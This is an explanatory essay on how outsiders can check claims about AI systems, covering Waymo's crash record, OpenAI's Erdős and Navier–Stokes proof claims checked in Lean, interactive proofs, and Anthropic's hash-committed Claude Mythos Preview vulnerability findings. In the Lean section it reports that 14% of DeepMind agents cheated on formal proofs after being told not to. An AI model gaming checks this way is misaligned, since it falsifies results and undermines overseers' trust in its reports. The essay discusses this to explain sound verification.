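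| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

These figures are averages, and Waymo's advantage varies by type of crash. At human rates, Waymo would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but it had 15, or 96% fewer. It had 88 front-to-rear collisions that caused an injury, 48% fewer than the 169 expected at human rates.

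The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or in old cars, so it may seem too easy to beat. Waymo says a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers is hard to calculate because nobody has good figures for how far they drive. It does cite a study of insurance claims, which the insurer Swiss Re did with Waymo, that compared Waymo's cars with recent-model cars driven by people. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than that group.

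Waymo's cars sometimes drive with nobody inside to get hurt, but this doesn't seem to explain its reduction in injury crashes. Its reduction in airbag crashes is about as large, and airbags open whether or not a car has passengers. The cars can also contact a human agent for information in confusing situations. The record therefore describes the cars together with this remote help, and a service without it might do worse.

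Waymo chose these methods itself, although its researchers have published them in peer-reviewed journals. One such paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers the first 56.7 million miles. The best independent check is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group.

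The IIHS researchers took the crash reports that companies had filed with the federal government from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and events that were not real crashes. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these police-reportable crashes over about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, it was 4% higher.

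IIHS is confident in the general result but criticizes the data behind it. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but its competitors do not. IIHS could therefore report how many crashes Cruise and Zoox had disclosed but not how safe their cars were. This allows selection among companies, because one with a poor record can withhold its mileage.

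Readers must also take Waymo's mileage on trust, but a small error in it would not change the conclusion. The human rate of injury crashes is about 5.6 times Waymo's, so if Waymo were no safer than people, it would have to have overstated its mileage more than fivefold.

### What a record without failures can show

The calculation about Tesla's video also works in reverse. If a car fails on 5% of trips, its chance of completing 60 trips without a failure is 0.95⁶⁰, again about 4.6%. Someone who sees 60 trips in a row, with no failures and no trips left out, can therefore be fairly sure that the failure rate is at most about 5%.

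To generalise this, let *f* be the failure rate and *n* the number of independent trials. The chance of no failures is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence level, the highest failure rate consistent with a perfect record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *f*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *f* is small, ln(1 − *f*) is almost equal to −*f*, so *f* ≈ 3/*n*. After 60 trials without a failure, the limit is 3/60, or 5%, and after 3,000 it is 0.1%. The true rate may be far lower, but we can't tell that from the record alone.

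Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Road crashes in the United States then killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Setting 3/*n* equal to that rate gives *n* = 275 million miles. A self-driving fleet would have to drive that far without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the distance.

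Waymo has now driven nearly that far, but distance alone is not enough to pass this test, because the 275 million figure assumes no deaths. One fatal crash would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths, so it counts them together with serious injuries. The national death rate is also the wrong benchmark for taxis that mostly drive in cities, because it includes freeways and country roads.

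Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so the same rule already gives useful results for them. Waymo reports no crashes with a serious injury or death in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, and describes each as a 100% reduction. The three results are not equally strong:

| City | Miles without such a crash | Highest rate consistent with the record, per million miles | Human rate, per million miles |
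|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.142 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.348 | 0.22 |

In Los Angeles, even Waymo's highest plausible rate is less than a third of the human rate. In Atlanta, Waymo has had no such crashes, but its highest plausible rate is still above the human rate, so its record there does not yet show that its cars are safer than human drivers. At the human rate, its cars would be expected to have about two such crashes over the distance they drove in Atlanta, with about a 15% chance of having none.

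### Why new software weakens an old record

The 3/*n* rule assumes that every mile carries the same risk. But Waymo can change the software in all its cars at once. Miles driven before an update are evidence about the earlier software, whose risk per mile may have been different.

If a new version had driven five million miles without a serious injury, its serious-injury rate, based on those miles alone, could still be as high as 0.6 per million miles, nearly three times the human rate. Its death rate could be as high as 60 per 100 million miles, about 55 times the rate Kalra and Paddock used. If Waymo restarted its count after every update, it might never drive one version far enough to learn much about its death rate.

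Waymo combines the miles driven by all versions of its software. It argues that separating them by version would leave too little data for each one, and that most of the miles are recent anyway because the service has grown so quickly. It also tests each new version against set criteria before release. On this view, the crash record is evidence about Waymo's approval process as well as its software. If many earlier versions passed the same checks and then drove safely, a new version that passes them will probably drive safely too.

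This is a sensible argument, but it is weaker for large changes than for small ones. A new set of sensors or a redesigned neural network might fail in ways that the old tests were not written to catch. New places raise the same problem. The cities in Waymo's record get hardly any snow, so even a long and excellent record in those cities is little evidence of how the cars would drive in a Minneapolis winter.

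### Trust without knowledge of the mechanism

A passenger in a Waymo taxi usually doesn't know how its software works, but the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek's work on computer simulations offers a reason to think this need not matter. In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), they argue that people can be justified in believing a simulation's result if it comes from a reliable process, even if the simulation involves far too many steps for anyone to check. Their theory, computational reliabilism, builds on the work of Alvin Goldman, whose example of a predicted eclipse appeared earlier.

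Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that a process is reliable: technical checks that the program does what it should and fits the real world, tests of whether its results hold up when conditions change, a history of successes and failures, and the judgement of experts. Tesla's video offered very little of this evidence. It left out the failures, and one prepared route could not show how the car coped with different conditions. Waymo's record supplies the history, and the IIHS study adds expert scrutiny.

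Their argument seems right for a passenger who takes a Waymo taxi through Phoenix on an ordinary day. If thousands of similar trips have gone well and the company has not hidden the bad ones, a diagram of the neural network would give the passenger little more reason to get in. People similarly trust medicines that trials have shown to work, even when nobody fully understands how.

Knowing how a self-driving car works becomes more useful when conditions change. Nobody can judge from a driving record alone whether a new city or a new version of the software is similar enough to the old one. An engineer who knows how the sensors detect a pedestrian may be able to predict that snow will interfere with them. Without that knowledge, the company has to gather a new record, preferably with a human driver ready to take over. So reliability can justify trust without understanding the mechanism, but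 mainly under the conditions where it has been measured.

Inkeri Koskinen raises a different objection in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (2024). Scientists constantly depend on colleagues' work that they cannot check. On a widely held view, this dependence calls for trust as well as reliance, and trust is appropriate only towards someone who can answer for what they did. An AI system cannot do that, and if it is also too opaque for the scientists who use it to vouch for how it reached a result, nobody can take full responsibility for that result.

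Koskinen writes about science, but the reliabilist's position is easier to defend for self-driving cars. A jury could hold Tesla partly responsible for the Key Largo crash without tracing the calculation that failed to stop the car, because the dispute was about decisions people at the company had made, such as where to let drivers use Autopilot, what to do about inattentive drivers and how to describe the product. Somebody can answer for such decisions even if nobody can explain every output of the software.

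But this only partly answers the objection. A court usually assigns responsibility after someone has been hurt, while a passenger wants to know beforehand whether the car is safe. Being able to sue a company does not make its cars reliable, but it can give the company a reason to make them safer and to describe them accurately.

Responsibility also matters for the record, because a passenger who relies on Waymo's crash rate is trusting people at Waymo to count honestly. Outsiders did not observe the 271 million miles. The federal regulator can investigate if Waymo's crash reports look inconsistent, but the crash rate also depends on the mileage, which Waymo reports voluntarily.

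## AI mathematics: the withdrawn Erdős claim and the Navier–Stokes proof

Relying on Waymo's crash rate means trusting Waymo's mileage figures. A mathematical proof can require much less trust because it is a checkable result, meaning that people can test whether it is correct without knowing or trusting the system that made it. OpenAI made three prominent claims about its models' mathematics between October 2025 and September 2026. The first was withdrawn within days, nine mathematicians confirmed the second, and the third came with a version of the proof that anyone can check by computer.

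### Ten solutions that were already in print

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom lists on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, claimed on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on another eleven. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim. Bloom replied that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed. The researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of the posts.

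Finding those papers was useful. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, thinks the most immediate way AI can help his field is by speeding up routine tasks such as literature searches. But readers of the posts took "found" to mean that the AI had worked out the solutions, when it had looked them up. Checking the ten solutions line by line would not have exposed the error, since a published proof can be correct. Someone had to know the literature, or at least know what Bloom meant by "open".

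### A new answer to a question from 1946

The second claim also concerned a problem posed by Erdős, who conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement of *n* points on a flat sheet can have many more pairs exactly one unit apart than a square grid has. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model produced a counterexample, an infinite family of arrangements that exceed Erdős's limit by a factor that grows like a power of *n*. Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026) reports that the model received only the statement of the problem.

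Nine mathematicians worked through the argument, rewrote it and published it under their own names. They included Bloom and the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, who said he would have recommended the result to a top journal without hesitation. Bloom's involvement is especially good evidence because he had corrected OpenAI seven months earlier and knows the literature on these problems well enough to have a good chance of recognising an old solution.

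The result was still more modest than a headline might suggest. A single counterexample is often easier to find than a proof that covers every case. This one extended one of Erdős's constructions, and its ingredients were already in the literature, though nobody had combined them. Outsiders could check the answer but could not run the model to see how often it succeeds.

This checking also takes a lot of experts' time. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about ten research problems, acknowledged that such arguments are hard to verify without expert review. For its next big claim, OpenAI published a proof that a computer could check.

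### What OpenAI proved about fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made a question about them one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The question is whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. Mathematicians call the second outcome "blowup".

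On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof of blowup, more than 160 pages long. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* is about these equations:

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* − *ν*Δ*u* + ∇*p* = *f*

∇ · *u* = 0

Here *u* is the velocity of the fluid at each point, *p* is its pressure, *ν* is its viscosity (internal friction) and *f* is an external force. The first equation is Newton's second law, and the second means that the fluid does not compress.

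According to the theorem, for every positive viscosity there is a force *f* under which a fluid starting at rest at time 0 moves smoothly before time 1. Its total kinetic energy stays below a fixed limit, but its top speed grows without bound as time 1 approaches. The force is smooth throughout, with no jumps or kinks, and acts only within a bounded region and for a limited time. Therefore, no smooth solution with bounded energy can exist for all time under that force.

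The official problem description, by Charles Fefferman of Princeton University, lists four statements and requires a proof of any one. Under statements A and B, smooth solutions always last forever when there is no external force, whether space is unlimited (A) or repeats periodically (B). Under C and D, which cover the same two kinds of space respectively, there is some smooth starting flow and smooth force for which no smooth solution lasts forever. OpenAI's theorem establishes C, and a variant of the construction establishes D. Neither result shows that a fluid can blow up without an external force.

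The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* suggested that the force might disqualify the result, and took OpenAI's decision not to claim the prize as a sign of doubt. This is speculation, and C and D expressly permit a force. Fefferman said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved." The Clay Institute's rules require a refereed publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians before it considers an award, so its decision would be years away even if OpenAI wanted the prize.

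The theorem is hard because the force must be smooth. Anyone can write down a flow that blows up and then define *f* as whatever force makes the equations balance, but that force would normally become infinite too, and the result would be uninteresting. OpenAI needed a flow in which the terms on the left of the first equation become infinite but cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth.

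Its solution is a spinning column of fluid that gets thinner and faster. When the time left before blowup falls to a hundredth of what it was, the column becomes about ten times narrower and ten times shorter, and its fluid moves about ten times faster. Its volume is then about 1,000 times smaller while the energy in each unit of volume is 100 times greater, so its total energy falls to about a tenth. Speed can therefore grow without limit while energy does not. Small ripples around the column carry momentum and supply the push that would otherwise have needed an infinite external force.

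### What an outsider can check

OpenAI also published the result in Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and from what the file has already proved. Until very recently, writing such proofs was "excruciatingly tedious" (Cook, 2026, *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*). GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to translate and verify this proof.

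Anyone with some programming experience can begin by compiling the files. The instructions in OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* involve installing Lean and running two commands, one to download Mathlib, a large public library of mathematics written in Lean, and one to check the proof. If a step does not follow, the process stops with an error.

A Lean file can compile even if its proof is incomplete. Someone writing in Lean can type "sorry" in place of a missing proof, or add an axiom that assumes the hard part. The next check is therefore to run the command "#print axioms", which lists the assumptions the final theorem depends on. *Leray–Hopf weak existence in Lean*, another project about the same equations, passes this check because its theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which mathematicians use routinely, and not on "sorry".

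This check matters more when the author is an AI system. According to The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs*, DeepMind ran 100 agents on 71 conjectures written in Lean and found that 14% cheated after being told not to.

The last check is to compare the formal statement with the official problem. Lean confirms that the code proves the theorem written in the file, but not that this theorem is the right one. Several earlier attempts to state the Navier–Stokes problem in Lean failed this check. Morrison (2025) pointed out a problem with one attempt, whose final statement said that a smooth solution either exists or breaks down for a "problem" that already included the starting conditions. The official problem covers all starting flows, but the claim that one particular flow either stays smooth or doesn't could be trivially true.

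In January 2026 somebody claimed to have solved the problem using those same definitions. In a discussion of the claim on a forum for Lean users (Vergo and Skrivan, 2026), Skrivan wrote that he thought the formal statement was wrong, partly because it gave the solution a finite end time, whereas a solution to the official problem has to last forever. A later project, *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, represents Fefferman's four statements directly, but warns that a two-dimensional toy model could satisfy its version of another Millennium problem.

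OpenAI also supplies files for Comparator, a program that checks whether a proof establishes a theorem stated in a separate, short file and uses only permitted axioms. A mathematician can study the short file and ignore the rest, but must still understand its definitions, such as those of "smooth" and "bounded energy" in Lean, and trust Mathlib where the file relies on it. Everyone must also trust the kernel, although thousands of people use it and programmers have written independent checkers. People who cannot read Lean have to rely on others to check that the formal statement matches the mathematical one, but that comparison is public, and anyone who finds a mismatch can point to the line.

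### The written proof and the Lean proof

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, showed that the Lean files do not check the 160-page paper. In their first example, a school-level one, they gave a chatbot a flawed proof of a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the formula as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a valid proof. The Lean file compiled even though the original argument was wrong.

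Bastounis and colleagues then compared parts of OpenAI's paper with the Lean code. One estimate in the paper measures a function's smoothness using four more derivatives than it uses for the result. The closest estimate in Lean uses five more, so it is a weaker claim, and its proof is different. Elsewhere, both an estimate and the argument for it differ. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean code supports the theorem but gives no assurance about the paper's own reasoning, which needs ordinary peer review. They do not say that the paper is wrong.

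Hansen believes the Lean code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. That would strengthen the case for the theorem, but a mathematician who wants to use a technique from the paper could not assume that Lean has verified it.

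People have begun that reading. In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, Lei and Ren (2026) call the result a major advance. That paper and its second part present the whole construction more readably, and Lei and Ren claim no mathematical contribution of their own. Others already treat the theorem as established. *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (Cao, Chi and Nie, 2026) starts from OpenAI's solution and shows that one can add a similar blowup near any given smooth flow without changing how that flow starts.

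In November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, posted a 79-page paper claiming blowup with no external force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that nobody outside their team had yet confirmed that the paper's Lean statement matched the real problem. The proof also depended on a numerical certificate that the team had not released.

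### Who had the ideas

Buckmaster and Alpöge were already in a dispute with OpenAI over the September proof. Lean cannot help resolve it, because a valid proof compiles whether its ideas came from a model, published papers or someone's private drafts.

People developed much of the approach. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa spent years building flows that blow up under an external force. According to Quanta Magazine, they stacked an infinite sequence of smooth layers, and by 2023 had produced a blowup in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. But the combined force was too rough for the Millennium problem. *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026) recounts that they and a colleague later extended the method to a version of Navier–Stokes with weakened viscosity, and that Alpöge and Buckmaster then made the force smooth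 for Euler. Fefferman called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

OpenAI's staff helped direct the AI agents' work. By their account in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), they assigned statements A to D to separate groups of agents. After one group solved an unforced version of the Euler problem, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them among the groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

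Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said the computing cost several million dollars. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that the 300 billion tokens (word fragments) the agents wrote on all the problems they attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the 130 billion used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. A monthly subscriber is buying something very different, even if OpenAI someday offers the same model.

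Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on related problems for most of a year, using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. They had a breakthrough in mid-August and published their proofs, with Lean versions, on 7 September. Buckmaster says OpenAI started only after hearing of their progress. He also says he asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts, and got no answer.

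OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted its effort on 1 September. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and it recognises their priority on the forced Euler problem. But it says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped to improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that Bubeck denied OpenAI had used the pair's prompts or proofs, and adds that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to theirs. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* notes that researchers now have to ask whether they can safely use an AI company's tools on unpublished work.

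Nobody outside OpenAI can inspect the training data, so anyone who accepts its assurance on this point has to do so on trust. The pair could have published a short code computed from their draft files to prove the drafts' date without revealing their contents, but this would not have shown whether anyone else had used the drafts.

Even if OpenAI's account is complete, the rumour helped by suggesting that a famous problem had become solvable, which made it worth spending millions of dollars to find out. Willison compares this with computer security, where a rumour of a flaw can now be enough for someone else to find it. The display is therefore strong evidence that the agents could complete the proof, but weaker evidence that they would have chosen the problem and the approach on their own.

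### The 722 manuscripts of October

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. When OpenAI published solutions to ten hard problems in August, Willison (2026) remarked in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that nobody knew how many others it had tried without success. This time, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI disclosed that it had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant.

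If each group corresponds to one problem, OpenAI published results on about 9% of the problems it tried. Tesla's video included no such count of attempts. The count is less informative than it looks, however, because OpenAI has not said which problems the model failed to solve. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT thinks it should. It also reports that several mathematicians suspect the model posed some of the questions itself, because they seemed too specific, or too contrary to expert opinion, for a person at OpenAI to have thought of them. A model's success on questions it chose is weak evidence that it can answer other people's.

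About 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean. If that share applies to the 372 groups, around 156 have one. Readers can repeat the checks described above for these, and the main risk to the theorem is that the formal statement does not match the intended problem. Checking this for 156 results is a lot of work, but far less than reading every proof. The accompanying text may still be wrong or unreadable.

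The other 216 or so have only the written argument. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data and warns that the unformalised ones may contain mistakes. Sutherland expects most of the release to prove correct or fixable, but he expects some serious errors and worries mainly about the results without Lean proofs. If one in twenty of these 216 were false, to use an invented figure, about eleven would be wrong, and readers would not know which until experts had worked through them all.

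Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, citing the website Retraction Watch, says that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of publishing them. A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others. OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error in the three withdrawn papers. If the proofs had been formalized in Lean, it would have rejected the step that depended on the wrong sign.

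Mathematicians disagree about how good the rest is. Michael Douglas of Harvard University called the release the start of "a new era". Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University described some of the texts as AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. The Association for Human Mathematics called on mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. An advisory group that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* says the group recommended that AI companies publish Lean proofs, explain how they selected the problems and pay for experts to analyse the results.

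### How a weak checker can use a source it does not trust

A small program can check the work of 10,000 agents because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, as with a sudoku. Interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in the 1980s, take this idea further. A checker with little computing power questions a very powerful prover that may be lying. The questions must be designed so that an honest prover can nearly always convince the checker of a true claim, while no prover, however clever, has more than a tiny chance of convincing it of a false one.

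Suppose a woman who cannot tell red from green wants to know whether two balls differ in colour. A friend says they do. She shows him one ball in each hand, puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. He has to say whether she swapped them. They repeat this 20 times. If the colours differ, he will always be right. If the balls are identical, he can only guess, and his chance of being right every time is less than one in a million. So if he is right every time, she can be almost certain that the colours differ, without seeing the difference herself or having to trust him. She must hide the result of the coin toss, though, because a friend as observant as Clever Hans might read it from her face.

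The same approach works for calculations too long for the checker to repeat. Take the formula *x* + 2*y* + 3*xy*, where *x* and *y* can each be 0 or 1. Its four values are 0, 1, 2 and 6, which add up to 9, but a dishonest prover says the total is 10. The checker asks for a simpler formula that gives the total over both values of *y* for any *x*. The true one is 5*x* + 2, which gives 2 when *x* is 0 and 7 when *x* is 1, for a total of 9. To defend its answer of 10, the prover has to send a false formula, such as 6*x* + 2, which gives 2 and 8.

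The checker now picks a random number, say 7, and substitutes it for *x*. The prover's formula gives 44. Using the original formula, the checker gets 7 when *y* is 0 and 30 when *y* is 1. These add up to 37, not 44, so the checker has caught the lie. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if the checker picks from a million numbers, the prover has at most a one in a million chance of going undetected.

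With two inputs this saves no work. With 50 inputs there would be about a million billion values to add up, but the checker needs only 50 rounds, one for each input, and a single calculation with the original formula at the end. A false answer in one round forces the prover to defend another false answer in the next, until the checker reaches one it can test for itself. The prover's total chance of escaping detection is at most 50 in a million.

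A Lean proof needs no such conversation, because the prover writes down every step and the kernel checks them all. That removes the element of luck, but it can make the proof enormous. In October OpenAI announced a proof of half of another Millennium problem, about the theory physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The Lean version has around a million lines. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists checked whether the Lean version corresponded to the problem. They said in November that they were satisfied, but that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

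### A checked proof and an unchecked answer

Selecting a success from many attempts doesn't weaken a checked proof, though it ruined Tesla's video as evidence about its cars. Suppose a model's attempts at a theorem are right one time in 1,000. By the formula for Tesla's repeated runs, 10,000 independent attempts would have a 99.995% chance of including at least one correct proof. The kernel would reject the failures and accept any correct proof, and the theorem would be as certain as if the model had succeeded on its first try.

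The model would still be wrong 99.9% of the time. Someone who asked it one question and couldn't check the reply would almost certainly get a wrong answer. OpenAI's model is surely right much more often than this invented one, but nobody can work out how often from a proof that compiled. The same model wrote the three manuscripts with the wrong sign. Most questions people ask a chatbot, such as whether a contract is fair or a symptom is serious, have no formal statement for Lean to check.

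In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI chatbot, about the October papers. The chatbot called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". The reply alone doesn't show whether the proof was flawed or the chatbot misjudged it.

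## Claude Mythos Preview: security findings the public could not inspect

A reported flaw in a computer program can be almost as easy to check as a Lean proof, because someone who has the program and a full report can often run a test and watch the program crash. But OpenAI could publish its proof without endangering anybody, while a full report of an unrepaired flaw also helps criminals. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. The company kept nearly all of them secret and offered the model only to selected organisations.

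### What the public could see at launch

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something it shouldn't, and an exploit is a working method of using one. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) claimed that the model could find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. They said that more than 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found had not yet been fixed.

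The main public examples were a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD (an operating system with a reputation for security), a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, and a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, for which the model had also written an exploit. Programmers could examine the code, so they did not have to take Anthropic's word that these flaws existed. The flaws varied in importance, and Carlini and colleagues wrote that the one in FFmpeg was not critical and would be hard to exploit.

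They also gave some idea of how many attempts lay behind the examples. The search that found the OpenBSD flaw took about 1,000 runs and cost less than $20,000. The successful run alone cost under $50, but they warned that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody knew beforehand which run would succeed.

Readers had only the company's word for everything else, including the thousands of other flaws, the browser exploits and a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers separate from one another. They also had only its word that Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked the model for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning. Like Hume's reader, the public had to judge the person reporting a wonder as well as the wonder itself.

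Even the public examples were open to dispute. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on unknown flaws because a model cannot have memorised those from its training data. In *Claude Mythos & Project Glasswing*, a hostile assessment, Ottenheimer (2026) objects that the FreeBSD code came from a shared source that MIT patched in 2007. FreeBSD copied the unpatched version in 2008, and Ottenheimer says that MIT's repair was in the model's training data. If he is right, the model may have recognised a missing repair, much as GPT-5 found Erdős solutions already in print. The finding still helped FreeBSD's users, whose version was vulnerable, but it would be weaker evidence that the model can discover something new.

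### Anthropic's reasons for secrecy

Security researchers usually give maintainers about 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing it. Anthropic follows this convention, and publishing thousands of unpatched flaws at once would have exposed everyone who used the software. Anthropic withheld the model because it could also be misused. Its May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), says that nobody, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model. Through Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 partners early access so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. It also published a 244-page model card, which describes the model's abilities and risks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had never before published a model card for a model it was not selling generally.

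These are good reasons for secrecy if the model is as capable as Anthropic said. But a company with a much weaker model could give the same reasons, so secrecy is weak evidence of the model's ability. If a company would make this announcement half as often when the claim was exaggerated as when it was true, the likelihood ratio is 2, and a reader who thought the claim 20% likely should raise that only to 33%. To justify more confidence, Anthropic needed a way to give outsiders evidence without revealing the flaws to attackers.

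### How a hash commitment works

One such method is a hash commitment, a short code computed from a secret document and published immediately. Once the document is released, anyone can use the code to confirm that it existed on that date and has not changed since.

Suppose a woman discovers that a shop's door doesn't lock. She wants to be able to prove later that she knew this today, but she doesn't want to tell thieves. She writes down the word DOOR and turns it into a number by a rule that everyone knows. Each letter stands for its place in the alphabet. She starts with the first letter, and for each further letter she multiplies by 7, adds the new letter's number and keeps only the last three digits:

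D: 4

O: 4 × 7 + 15 = 43

O: 43 × 7 + 15 = 316

R: 316 × 7 + 18 = 2230, which becomes 230

She publishes 230. Once the shop has fixed the lock, she reveals the word, and anyone can repeat the sum and get 230. If she claimed the word was ROOF instead, they would get 020 and know she had changed it.

This toy rule is insecure because it has only 1,000 possible codes. PLUG also gives 230, so she could have switched to that word without anyone noticing. A thief could run a dictionary through the rule and get a short list of likely words. Anthropic used SHA-3, a public standard. The version in its launch post has about 2.7 × 10⁶⁷ possible codes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two documents with the same code. A thief couldn't guess the document either, because the guess would have to match a long technical report exactly.

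The launch post contained 15 of these hashes, for reports and exploits that Anthropic could not yet publish. They prove that 15 files existed by April, but not that the files describe flaws that were real, new or serious. Carlini and colleagues themselves note that the files "could be empty". After Anthropic publishes a file, other people can test the flaw it describes, but the hash still won't show whether the model or a person found it.

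The hashes did give Anthropic something to lose. It promised to publish each document no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw to those responsible for the software, so a bluff would have been exposed by then.

### Opening only the successes

A publisher can cheat with genuine hashes by revealing only the reports that proved correct. Suppose a company publishes hashes of 100 reports, and 30 turn out to describe real flaws. If it reveals those 30 and never mentions the others, its audience sees 30 correct reports out of 30, each with proof of its date. Someone could likewise publish separate hashes of "home win", "away win" and "draw" before a football match, then reveal whichever came true.

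A complete public ledger prevents this. The publisher adds every report to one list before anyone knows how it will turn out, never removes an entry, and sets a deadline for opening each one. The audience counts any entry still unopened at its deadline as a failure. The company above would then have a success rate of 30%, whether or not it opened the other 70 reports.

In May Anthropic started a ledger of this kind, which had 7,349 entries by 2 November. *About this dashboard* (2026) says that Anthropic never removes a hash and explains how to check an opened report against its hash. But the ledger covers only findings that Anthropic has reported to maintainers or plans to report. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidates by that date, so most of the selection happened before anything reached the ledger.

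Anthropic can also withdraw an entry before opening it. The public then sees only the hash, its date and the word "withdrawn". An outsider can't tell whether the finding was false or already known, or whether Anthropic edited the report and entered it again under a new hash. The dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared, so only a copy that somebody else saved proves when a hash was public.

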